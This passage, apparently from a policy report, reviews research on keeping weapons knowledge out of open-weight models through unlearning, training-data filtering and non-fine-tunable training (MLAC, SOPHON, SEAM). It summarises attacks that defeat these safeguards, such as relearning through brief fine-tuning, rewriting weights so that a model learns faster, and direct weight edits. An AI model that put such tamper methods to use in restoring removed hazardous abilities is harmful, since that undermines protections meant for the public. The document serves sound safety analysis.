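Relearning, the recovery of removed knowledge through later fine-tuning, turned out to need very little data. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) recovered most of the hazardous ability in RMU models by fine-tuning them on ten examples unrelated to the erased subject. Editing the models' internal activity, without retraining, worked about as well. As with TAR, the knowledge must have survived in the weights.

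Deeb and Roger (2024) tested the same suspicion more strictly in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They applied unlearning to sets of facts that a model knew, such as the years in which events happened, then fine-tuned the model on some of the facts and asked it about the rest. The facts could not be worked out from one another, so the fine-tuning would not have helped a model that had lost the other facts. For knowledge acquired in pretraining, the model regained 88% of its original accuracy on the facts left out of the fine-tuning.

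Deeb and Roger also found that unlearning looks more effective when researchers erase facts they taught the model by fine-tuning than when they erase facts it learned in pretraining. A laboratory that demonstrates its method on fine-tuned facts may therefore overstate how well it would work on real weapons knowledge, which a model picks up in pretraining from many scattered sources.

Later studies using different material found much the same thing. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that fine-tuning on public medical articles could make an unlearned model produce harmful knowledge about biological weapons again. Che and colleagues compared tampering attacks and found that 16 steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo the best unlearning methods.

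These results also weaken the hope that small groups would lack suitable texts for fine-tuning, since they may be able to use ordinary medical articles instead of a weapons archive.

### Hidden knowledge and removed knowledge

Researchers now commonly explain these failures by saying that unlearning hides knowledge without removing it. An experiment with image classifiers supports this explanation. In *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), Siddiqui and colleagues made classifiers unlearn particular training pictures, which lowered accuracy on those pictures to around 50%. When they then fine-tuned the classifiers only on the other pictures, accuracy on the unlearned ones rose to nearly 100%. A classifier trained from scratch without those pictures stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning.

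Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give a miniature example in which one can follow the hiding by hand. Their model is a single number, $\theta$, which starts at zero. It meets one harmful example, whose secret $Y$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, and afterwards only harmless examples, whose correct answer is zero. Each training step moves $\theta$ a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the right answer. If $k$ harmless examples follow the harmful one, the model ends at

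$$\theta=\eta\,(1-\eta)^{k}\,Y$$

With $\eta=0.1$ and $k=50$, this is about $\pm 0.0005$. Anyone who looks at the model's output sees practically zero and might conclude that $Y$ has been erased, but the sign of $\theta$ still reveals $Y$ with certainty.

It would be natural to infer that a developer who did remove all the information would be safe. Rosati and colleagues argue that this does not follow either. What an agreement would want is a guaranteed minimum recovery time, meaning the number of fine-tuning steps before the model's error on the restricted material falls below some threshold $\epsilon$. The trouble is that one can rewrite a model's weights in many ways that leave all its answers the same. The rewritten versions contain exactly as much information as the original, yet they can learn at different speeds. So a guarantee $B$ that rests on information content alone has to hold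 for the fastest learner among them:

$$B\;\le\;\inf_{g\in G}\;\tau^{\epsilon}\big(T_g(\theta)\big)$$

Here $G$ is the set of possible rewritings, $T_g(\theta)$ is the model after rewriting $g$, and $\tau^{\epsilon}$ is the rewritten model's recovery time. The fastest rewritten version can recover very quickly. Rosati and colleagues construct a model whose last stage gives the same output whatever the question, so its output reveals nothing. The earlier stages still sort their inputs usefully, and a single fine-tuning step restores the ability. In their experiments on published models with 6.9 billion weights, a rewriting that took little compute largely closed the gap in relearning speed between a model trained on filtered data and one trained on unfiltered data.

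The construction is artificial, and nobody claims that real unlearned models recover in one step because of it. It matters for certification because an inspector who could somehow prove that a released model contained no weapons information would still not know how long a government would need to add it.

### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

Some work has made removal last longer by using distillation, which means training a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing one. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) begin *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* with a case in which removal did not last. They trained a model that had learned unwanted material to imitate another that had never seen it. Judged by its outward behaviour, the model had unlearned the material perfectly, but a few steps of fine-tuning reversed this.

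A new model, trained from random weights on the outputs of the unlearned model, relearned the knowledge far more slowly. This is probably because the hidden knowledge remains in the unlearned model's weights but no longer affects its outputs, so a new model trained only on those outputs copies the behaviour without acquiring the knowledge.

Training a pupil from nothing is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a partial version called UNDO. The developer unlearns first, then damages the weights by mixing in random noise, and finally repairs the damaged model by having it imitate the undamaged unlearned one:

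$$\theta_{\mathrm{noised}}=(1-m)\,\theta_{\mathrm{unlearned}}+m\,\beta N$$

In this formula, $N$ is a set of random weights, $\beta$ scales them, and $m$ runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (starting from scratch). More damage destroys more of the hidden knowledge but takes more computation to repair. At the strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining would need. It required the developer to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data as wanted or unwanted, whereas filtering requires labeling all of it.

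UNDO would still be expensive for a large model. If the proportion held for GPT-4, it would have added between $47 million and $62 million to the reported cost of pretraining. The proportion may not hold, because it comes from small models and artificial tasks, such as forgetting Korean while keeping English, or forgetting multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. Lee and colleagues also found that the method made unlearning more durable on WMDP. A company that already distils its large models into smaller ones for sale would pay much less, since it could do the unlearning before that distillation.

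The most that distillation can offer a treaty is a model equivalent to one that was never trained on the subject, and such a model can still be trained on it later. A weapons laboratory would have to train it on the laboratory's own archive instead of using medical articles to recover erased knowledge, and nobody has published a measurement of the resources a state would need to do that. The warning from Rosati and colleagues applies here too, because the evidence for UNDO is a comparison of relearning speeds under attacks that the researchers chose.

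The second *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a list of research priorities that drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, still counts the problem as open. Its priorities include methods that make released models reliably unlearn dangerous abilities, and tests of whether someone could easily retrain those abilities. It describes careful filtering of the training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove.

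### What a developer can cut out

Suppose that the engineering worked. Unlearning would still need a body of knowledge that a developer can separate from everything that customers pay for. The loss function of RMU shows what happens otherwise. Imagine that the same passage belongs in both sets, because a weapons programme and a civilian customer need the same skill to deal with it. For each token, training then looks for the activity $h$ that minimises $\lVert h-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert h-h_{\theta_0}\rVert^2$, and the answer is

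$$h=\frac{c\,u+\alpha\,h_{\theta_0}}{1+\alpha}$$

This is a weighted average of nonsense and the original, with weight $\alpha$ on the original. A large $\alpha$ preserves the skill for everyone and a small one destroys it for everyone, so no setting keeps it for the customer while removing it for the weapons programme.

Knowledge of how to turn a pathogen into a weapon is the best candidate to erase without much harm to a model's other uses. Few people have a legitimate need for the details, specialists can recognise the texts that contain them, and a model that lacks them can still help with homework or a hospital's paperwork. But some of this knowledge overlaps with what vaccine researchers need, since they study how viruses spread and evade immunity. The extra damage that RMU did to virology scores suggests that current methods also remove useful knowledge close to the dangerous kind.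 Casper and colleagues leave open whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless training data. A model with a strong grasp of general biology might work out some of what the developer erased.

Most military uses have no comparable body of knowledge to erase. The general staff's planning tool needs the same skills as a delivery firm's. Recognising a tank in a photograph takes the same abilities as counting cars at a junction. Writing software for a drone is mostly ordinary programming. A developer could perhaps make a model worse at handling military vocabulary, but a staff officer could describe the battalions as delivery vans and still get the plan.

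Computer security lies between these cases. Finding a flaw in a program to fix it is nearly the same work as finding it to exploit it. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open problem, and several Chinese companies encountered it in the autumn of 2026.

### The Chinese releases with reduced hacking ability

In October China's Ministry of Commerce proposed to ban exports of AI tools able to attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson, November) reports that Chinese developers began to release models with weaker offensive abilities soon afterwards. The companies mostly describe data filtering, not unlearning, but their releases still show what developers try to separate and how they test the result.

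On 4 November Tencent announced Hy4, a model with 770 billion weights, and promised to publish them within days. Sunil and Baptista's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* reports that the company limited the model's security training to defensive uses and left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and probing them for weaknesses. IT之家's *腾讯 Hy4 正式开源，混元 LLM 系列实现全量开放* reports that the weights appeared on four download sites on 20 November, under a licence that permits anyone to modify them. The training data still covered writing proof-of-concept code, which shows that a flaw in a program is real by triggering it. Defenders use such code to confirm what needs fixing, but writing it is also an early step in many attacks.

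Two of Tencent's own security laboratories audited the model and found no obvious offensive risk. Tencent also published a document with its cybersecurity and biosecurity results. Neither Sunil and Baptista nor IT之家 mentions any test of how quickly Hy4 regained the ability when fine-tuned on the missing material.

Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba presented on 16 November, is a closed model with 2.4 trillion weights. According to ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026), the company kept training data for detecting, verifying and repairing software flaws and removed data meant to strengthen attacks. After pretraining, it added safety training for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Alibaba's own experts reviewed the result, but La Opinión's *Alibaba presenta Qwen4-Max, un modelo de IA con nuevas barreras de seguridad* notes that nobody has verified it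 independently. The announcement does not cover how well these measures would survive tampering. Outsiders cannot retrain Qwen4-Max because Alibaba keeps the weights, but they may soon be able to retrain smaller models from the same family, which Alibaba plans to publish, according to Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*.

The most informative result comes from a third company, Moonshot, which removed cyber-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and from the practice environments in which the model learned by trial and error, but kept general coding skills. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the released model scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the measures scored 90.5%. The filtered model still beat its predecessor.

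If these unverified figures are right, removing the subject lowered the model's score by about a tenth, and ordinary progress in coding more than made up the loss. This is what we would expect from the separability argument for a skill that consists largely of programming. Moonshot needed a version without the restrictions to make this comparison, and the Chinese government could ask for that version.

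None of the published accounts of the three releases describes a relearning test. Li Xiaojian, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material balanced cost and effectiveness well but was not perfect. The research firm SemiAnalysis found in October that leading Chinese developers had published ordinary safety results for only 3.6% of 857 released models, according to Kiến Thức.

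### Which conversions unlearning could hinder

Of the two conversions described at the start, unlearning could hinder only the weapons laboratory's assistant, and only where the assistant relies on narrow technical knowledge that the model acquired in pretraining. It cannot hinder the general staff's planning tool, or uses in image recognition, software and supply. After ordinary unlearning, the laboratory could recover the knowledge with a few steps of fine-tuning on almost any text. If distillation follows unlearning, the laboratory would have to supply the knowledge itself.

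A state weapons programme can usually restore erased knowledge to a model from its own archive, and much of what matters most about nuclear weapons was never in the public text the model learned from. Such a programme is more likely to want a released model for its general ability to read thousands of old test reports, spot patterns across them and write analysis code, which no developer would erase. Durable unlearning would do more against a small group that has no archive and hopes to get the knowledge from the model.

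## Keeping weapons knowledge out of the training data

Unlearning mostly hides knowledge that a model has already acquired, whereas data filtering keeps the relevant text out of pretraining. If the model never learned the subject, fine-tuning cannot uncover it, and an attacker has to teach it from texts that contain it. How hard this is depends on how much good material the attacker has and how long the teaching takes. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training the same model several times from random weights, with and without filtering.

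### The filter and its cost

The filter targets the biology that the WMDP questions cover. The makers of WMDP had gathered 24,453 scientific papers as examples of text to erase. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 of these papers and then check that each term was relevant to biological risk, which produced a blocklist of 6,178 terms. A simple text search then checked every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two blocked terms, about 92% of the total, stayed in the training data.

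The remaining documents could go to a small classifier that estimates how likely each one is to contain the unwanted knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained such a classifier on 198,184 labelled documents and set it to reject anything it rated above about 1%, because they preferred losing harmless text to keeping harmful text.

The blocklist is imprecise without this second stage. On a test set it caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Its terms include "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccines", so it would discard a lot of ordinary medical writing. The "strong filter" nevertheless used the blocklist alone and removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining. The "weak filter" did the same in that phase but added the classifier in a shorter final phase, which uses more scientific text.

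Building the two-stage filter and running it over all the data took $2.62\times10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, only 0.83% of the roughly $3.14\times10^{22}$ used to train one model. About half of the filtering operations went to generating examples to train the classifier, which a developer would need to do only once per subject.

### What the filtered models had lost

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens, mostly English web pages. One training run took about five days on 128 high-end GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the biosecurity part of WMDP, so these models are weaker than others of their size.

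O'Brien and colleagues also found that the test was easier to game than its scores suggest. Always choosing the longest answer gave 46%, and for 405 of the 1,273 questions, three other language models all chose the correct answer without seeing the question. They dropped those 405 questions and added a second test in which the model rates each possible answer separately, so it cannot compare them. Guessing scores 25% on both tests. The last column averages four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

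| Model | Restricted knowledge, multiple choice | Restricted knowledge, answers rated separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

On the harder test, the filtered models did no better, or barely better, than guessing. Unlike the TAR models, they kept their general ability. The unfiltered model's absolute lead was modest because it did not know much either. The experiment cannot show what filtering would remove from a model that scores 80% or 90%.

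### How the filtered models held up under attack

The longest attacks fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on the WMDP papers, 305 million tokens in all. Qi and colleagues had used a tenth as many steps against TAR, with far less text. The filtered models were the most resistant in every comparison except one, an attack on the model's internal activity that worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice test but not on the other test. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over earlier safeguards.

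Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit-breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles a finished model's internal activity on harmful text. The same fine-tuning left the filtered models' scores on the restricted tests unchanged. This is the clearest evidence that filtering achieves something unlearning does not, because the filtered models had no hidden biology knowledge for the fine-tuning to restore.

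O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents full of false biology to the training data. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on such documents often raised scores on restricted knowledge.

Some later work suggests that filtering could become more effective as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which spares more of the surrounding text. This slowed the largest models' learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000 in computation, and the effect grew with model size. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered out medical text and also trained the model to do worse on medicine during pretraining. To match an unfiltered model, a model with a billion weights trained this way needed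 over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as one that had only been filtered.

Other results are less encouraging. Casper and colleagues point to tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, in which filtering was ineffective. They conclude that filtering works for whole fields of science, but not for narrow topics or for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests. However, the more of a field the developer filters out, the less useful the model is to civilian biologists. Filtering is also harder because training data comes in many languages, and a developer may discover that a filter has failed only at the end of a long and expensive training run.

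Models trained on biological sequences may be harder to protect. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that attackers might still recover abilities that filtering was meant to remove, either by fine-tuning the model or by probing it (reading information out of its internal activity). *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that other researchers improved some dual-use abilities of the genome model Evo 2 by fine-tuning it on the viral genomes its developers had left out of the training data. There is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so nobody can say how much of the lost ability this restored.

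### Supplying the missing material

A model trained on filtered data can still use documents given to it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, intending each to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and easy with it. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. Filtering therefore does not stop someone who already has the relevant documents from using the model to work with them, even without tampering.

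Circuit-breaking impaired the models on these questions, so combining it with filtering covers more kinds of attack. But no combination withstood attacks that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model that only repeats what a search tool finds adds little, because its user could have searched directly. That is reassuring about novices, but the weapons laboratory's assistant would get its facts from the laboratory's own archive. Filtering might still make the assistant worse at interpreting those facts. The open-book test doesn't show whether it would, because each answer was in the abstract. Working out why an experiment failed may take background knowledge that the filter removed.

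The same archive would help a laboratory that chose to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not much, since anyone who can run a hundred can almost certainly run thousands. They place more hope in the difficulty of finding good training text. Making the WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. That is twenty times the budget of an individual professional hacker (OC2), but 2% of an OC4 budget. A government with its own weapons archive would not have to spend it.

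Tests have also used less computation than a state could. The longest attack took 17 hours on two GPUs, about 0.2% of the GPU time needed to train the model. An online forum post, *What attack budget are you imagining defending against?*, suggests assuming 1% to 10% of training compute for an adversary such as China.

Filtering can also make a released model harder for the developer's own government to convert to weapons use, unless the developer has trained an unfiltered version of the same size to measure the filter's effect. A developer could avoid training that version by measuring the effect on small models, provided that the results carry over to large ones. Rathi and Radford found that filtering is more effective on larger models, which gives some support for this.

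### Why proof of absence is not proof of slow recovery

The objection that Rosati and colleagues raised to unlearning in October 2026 also applies to filtering. A model that lacks some knowledge may still learn it quickly, just as a Spanish speaker who knows no Portuguese will learn it sooner than someone who speaks neither language. A filtered model has still been trained on a great deal of ordinary biology and chemistry, which may make the missing subject easy to learn. An attacker can also first rewrite the weights into a version that gives the same answers but learns faster.

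The formal argument uses mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much one can find out about $A$ by examining $B$. Let $\mathcal{D}_H$ be a set of harmful texts drawn independently of everything else in the training data, and let $\Theta$ be the released weights. If the filter removes all of $\mathcal{D}_H$, the weights cannot depend on it. The same is true after any reversible rewriting $T_g$ of the weights:

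$$I(\mathcal{D}_H;\Theta)=0 \quad\text{and}\quad I(\mathcal{D}_H;T_g(\Theta))=0$$

A guarantee based only on this quantity has to promise the same minimum recovery time, $B(0)$, for every model in which it is zero. Rosati and colleagues give a tiny model that shows how little it could promise. The model multiplies its input $x$, which is either $+1$ or $-1$, by two stored numbers, $a$ and $b$. The restricted ability is to return $x$ itself, so an attacker wants $ab=1$. With a step size of 1, each step of fine-tuning changes the two numbers by

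$$\Delta a=(1-ab)\,b,\qquad \Delta b=(1-ab)\,a$$

One developer could release the model with $a=0$ and $b=1$, and another could release it with both numbers at zero. Both versions return zero whatever the input, so neither output reveals anything about the right answer. In the first version, one fine-tuning step changes $a$ to 1 and the model answers perfectly. In the second, both changes are zero at every step, so this kind of fine-tuning never changes the model, though an attacker could set $b$ to 1 by hand. Because the first version recovers in one step, a guarantee that covers every model with zero information can be at most one step, or $B(0)\le 1$.

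### The test on the Deep Ignorance models

Rosati and colleagues then tested the published models from *Deep Ignorance*, comparing the strong-filter model with the unfiltered one. They rewrote the weights in a way that left each model's answers unchanged and required no extra training or data. Then they fine-tuned on 1,173 WMDP biosecurity questions for 293 updates and tested on 100 held-out questions. The figures are averages over three runs, except in the last column, which gives the median.

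| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-back questions | Updates to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

As released, the filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered one, as O'Brien and colleagues would expect. After its weights were rewritten, it matched the unfiltered model on the training questions. Rewriting the unfiltered model's weights in the opposite direction made it learn more slowly than the filtered one, even though its training data had not been filtered. An inspector who measured recovery time on the files as released could therefore conclude that a model lacked knowledge when its weights had only been written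 in a form that slows learning.

Early in their paper, Rosati and colleagues conclude from these runs that the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* is an artefact of how the model is written down. Their results do not fully support this. Accuracy on the training questions partly reflects memorised answers, and on the held-back questions rewriting closed only 8.7 points of the 14.7-point gap between the two released models. They also sped up the filtered model but not the unfiltered one. A real attacker would choose the fastest version of either, and the filter's advantage might reappear if the fastest versions of both were compared.

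The experiment was also small, with one benchmark, three runs per condition and about 1,200 examples, whereas the longest attacks by O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens. It used the plainest form of gradient descent, and the mathematics that predicts the effect of rewriting does not automatically apply to other training methods. O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but they had already acknowledged that tests like theirs could show only a minimum for what an attacker might achieve, and that stronger attacks probably existed.

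The theoretical result does not depend on these runs. In their discussion, Rosati and colleagues describe it more cautiously, as a limit on what can be certified from the absence of weapons knowledge alone. They do not present it as an argument against filtering, which can still slow attacks in practice.

### What a guarantee would need

A guarantee of slow recovery would have to specify which attacks it covers, including the training method, the weights the attacker may change, the data, and the point at which an attack counts as successful. It would also have to limit how much progress any of those attacks could make at every stage of retraining, because how readily a model learns changes as it is retrained, and a measurement at release may soon be out of date. The limit would have to hold even if the attacker first rewrote the model into whatever form within their reach could be retrained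 fastest. If the guarantee is stated in money or computation, it would have to count the money or computation used for the rewriting.

Nobody has such a result for a large language model trained on filtered data. Rosati and colleagues prove a bound on recovery time, but it gives conditions under which recovery must succeed within a certain number of steps. A guarantee needs conditions under which recovery cannot succeed within that many steps.

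Even the first step, proving that the training data lacked the material, would be difficult. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* missed about one relevant document in fifty on its test set, and it searched mostly English text for a subject that specialists had already labelled. To check a company's claim, an inspector would need the full training data and evidence that the released weights came from that data alone. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

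The attacker's data would be the hardest item for an agreement between states to specify. Testers can use public papers as a stand-in, but the guarantee would have to hold against archives they are not allowed to see. The guarantee would also cover only retraining, so it would not apply to a laboratory that put its own reports in the prompt without changing the weights.

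## Models built to resist fine-tuning

The developer of a non-fine-tunable model tries to make retraining itself fail, whereas tamper-resistant training tries to keep a safeguard working through it. A non-fine-tunable model works as released, but when someone fine-tunes it for a restricted task, it learns very slowly, gets stuck or loses its other abilities. If this worked perfectly, someone converting the model would gain nothing from the developer's pretraining. The techniques overlap with TAR's, and TAR grew out of the first of them.

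### Raising the price of harmful use

The idea comes from Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*. They assumed that the weights of capable models would sooner or later reach everyone, through release or through leaks, and proposed to make harmful uses so expensive that an attacker would prefer to start from scratch. They called the technique task blocking, and they defined its success by comparison with an untrained model. If the attacker has $n$ examples of the harmful task, the benefit of having the released model is

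$$\mathcal{E}^{\,n}_{\mathrm{data}}(\theta)=\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\mathcal{M}\big(f(\theta,D_n)\big)-\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\mathcal{M}\big(f(\theta^{r},D_n)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the released weights, $\theta^{r}$ is a set of random weights, $D_n$ is the examples, $\mathcal{M}$ is the score on the task, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of fine-tuning methods that the attacker has the resources to try. Blocking succeeds when the difference is zero or less. A second measure counts how much computation the released model saves an attacker who wants to reach a given score.

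Meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC) has the two nested loops that TAR later adopted. The inner loop simulates fine-tuning on the harmful task, and the outer loop adjusts the starting weights to make that fine-tuning less successful while keeping the error on a permitted task low. MLAC also improves the simulated attacker during training by tuning its learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and the final layer it starts from. On yes-or-no tasks, a model that is always wrong is as useful to an attacker as one that is always right, because the attacker can reverse its answers. MLAC therefore lets the simulated attacker rescale the outputs before the error is measured.

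Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on a miniature version of BERT, an early language model from Google. The permitted task was to identify a person's profession from a short professional biography. The harmful task was to identify the person's gender, with every pronoun changed to "they" to make this difficult. After 50,000 steps of MLAC, they gave an attacker 50 attempts at finding good settings and up to 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. The attacker did about as well as one who began with random weights, at every dataset size they tried. An older method that removes the information without simulating fine-tuning made no difference.

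"As hard as training from scratch" therefore meant that, given the same few examples, the protected model scored no better than an untrained copy of a tiny network. Henderson and colleagues left the question of computation for later work. They also warned that blocking may be difficult when data are cheap or plentiful, since even an untrained model might then learn the task. A weapons laboratory with its own data archive is much closer to that situation than to the one they tested.

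### How SOPHON works

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, applied the idea to image models and coined the term non-fine-tunable learning. They set two objectives. The first, intactness, is that the protected model still does its original job about as well as before. The second, non-fine-tunability, is that adapting it to a restricted domain costs as much as training a new model for that domain, or more. Together these give one quantity to minimise:

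$$\min_{\theta}\;-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_A,\,\phi\sim\Phi}\,\mathcal{L}\big(\phi(f_\theta(x))\big)+\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_S}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x)\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model, $\mathcal{D}_A$ is the set of restricted images, and $\mathcal{D}_S$ is the set of original images. The fine-tuning method $\phi$ is drawn from a set $\Phi$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the error, and $\mu$ is the weight given to the original task. The first term rewards high error after fine-tuning on the restricted images.

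Deng and colleagues alternate two kinds of training for 800 rounds. In the first, they fine-tune a copy of the model for 50 steps on restricted images, with a randomly chosen learning rate and number of images per step. They measure the copy's error on other restricted images after each step, add up these errors, and adjust the original weights to make the simulated fine-tuning less successful. The second is a step of ordinary training on the original images, which repairs the damage to the model's normal performance.

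The obvious way to make a model fail is to reverse the usual training signal, and Deng and colleagues found that this destabilises training. The usual loss for a classifier pushes harder the more wrong the model is, so a developer who trains towards wrong answers pushes harder and harder until the numbers overflow. They needed losses whose push fades as the model gets worse, and designed two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ICE}}=-\log(1-\hat{y}_{\mathrm{true}}),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KLU}}=-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\log(C\,\hat{y}_j)$$

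Here $\hat{y}_j$ is the probability the model gives to class $j$ of $C$, and $\hat{y}_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the probability it gives to the right answer. The first loss is low when the right answer gets almost no probability. The second is lowest when the model spreads its probability evenly over all the classes. The first restricts honest users less. On photographs of faces, it can block guesses about race and still allow other classifications, whereas the second blocks every classification. Image generators work by predicting the noise in a picture and subtracting it. For these, a third loss trains the model to predict no noise on restricted pictures, so it cannot remove the noise from them.

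### What SOPHON achieved

The main test used a classifier with 54 million weights, trained to recognise ten simple kinds of object. The restricted domain was CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, on which guessing scores 10%. After 20 passes through the restricted data, a new model trained from scratch scored 62.7% and the unprotected model scored about 85%. The protected model scored 10.4% to 15.2%, depending on which parts of it the attacker retrained, and its accuracy on its original job fell from 99.6% to 96.2%. Results were similar with four other restricted sets of pictures and with four other classifier designs. A generator trained on everyday objects also resisted adaptation to celebrity faces.

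The main test used one training algorithm. When Deng and colleagues tried five, two left the protected model near 10%, but accuracy began to climb with the other three, so they continued those runs for another 30 passes. One of the three gave very erratic results, averaging 49.8%. The other two ended at 78.8% and 75.6%, better than training from scratch and not far below the unprotected model. Deng and colleagues count this as a partial success for the attacker and estimate that it took ten times the effort of training from scratch, 40 to 50 passes instead of three or four. One of the two successful algorithms was the one they had simulated while building the protection, so the protection failed against an attack it was designed to resist once training ran long enough.

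In SOPHON's experiments, training from scratch means training a new classifier on at most 50,000 small pictures, and even ten times that takes little computing. For a large language model, training from scratch would mean repeating the pretraining, and a defence that really required ten times that much computing would stop almost every government. The experiments give no reason to expect such a defence, since they did not include language models and Deng and colleagues do not know whether the results would carry over.

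### SEAM and the collapse of general ability

SOPHON tries to trap the model at a point from which fine-tuning makes no progress. SEAM lets the attacker's training proceed but makes it damage everything else the model can do. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) developed SEAM for models with 3 to 8 billion weights in *Self-Destructive Language Models*.

It relies on gradients. A gradient is the list of small changes to the weights that would raise the error fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Let $g_a$ be the gradient on harmful examples, $g_b$ the gradient on ordinary ones, and $\eta$ the learning rate. After one step of harmful fine-tuning, the error on ordinary text, $\mathcal{L}_b$, becomes approximately

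$$\mathcal{L}_b(\theta-\eta g_a)\approx\mathcal{L}_b(\theta)-\eta\,g_a\!\cdot g_b$$

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, $g_a\cdot g_b$ is negative and the error on ordinary text rises. SEAM trains the model until they do:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ul}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{up}}+\beta\,\frac{g_a\cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

The first term, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ul}}$, makes the model worse at producing harmful answers, so an attacker needs more fine-tuning steps and damages the model more in the process. The middle term, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{up}}$, trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which also turned out to keep its general ability stable. The last term is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is $-1$ when they are opposed. The multipliers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the three terms.

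Wang and colleagues then attacked a protected version of Meta's Llama-2-7B with 1,000 harmful examples over 250 steps. An automatic classifier produces the harmfulness score. The ability score is an average over four general tests. Both are percentages, averaged over 20 runs.

| Learning rate of the attack | Harmfulness, unprotected | General ability, unprotected | Harmfulness, SEAM | General ability, SEAM |
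|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| Middle | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| Highest | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

After the strongest attacks, the model produced strings of disconnected words. Wang and colleagues tried to restore one such model with 10,000 further examples and recovered almost nothing. That failure matters little in practice if an attacker can start again from a fresh copy.

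Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if harmfulness exceeds 10% while general ability stays above 30%. They report that no attack in their main series met both conditions, but three results elsewhere in the paper do. Two come from versions of Llama 3, with harmfulness of 12.6% and 17.5%. For the third, the developers trained the protection on seven of fourteen categories of harm and attacked with the other seven. The gentlest attack reached 11.7% harmfulness and left general ability almost intact. These are mild failures, since the unprotected models scored between 27% and 78% under the same attacks. The third is still a concern for weapons work, because a developer would have to prepare the protection without seeing the weapons laboratory's texts.

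An attack that edits the weights directly, without fine-tuning, succeeded 98% of the time against SEAM and 99% of the time against the unprotected model. Kuo and colleagues found the same weakness in other defences. An extra round of refusal training lowered the success rate to 36%, which is still far too high for a safeguard against someone who can try repeatedly. SEAM's developers ran all of these tests, and they left attacks tailored to SEAM and tests on very large models to later research.

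### Slowing down all training

The methods so far rest on experiments, and none has a proof that an attacker must take a certain amount of time. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tried to supply the theory in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* in February 2026, eight months before the result on missing knowledge and recovery time.

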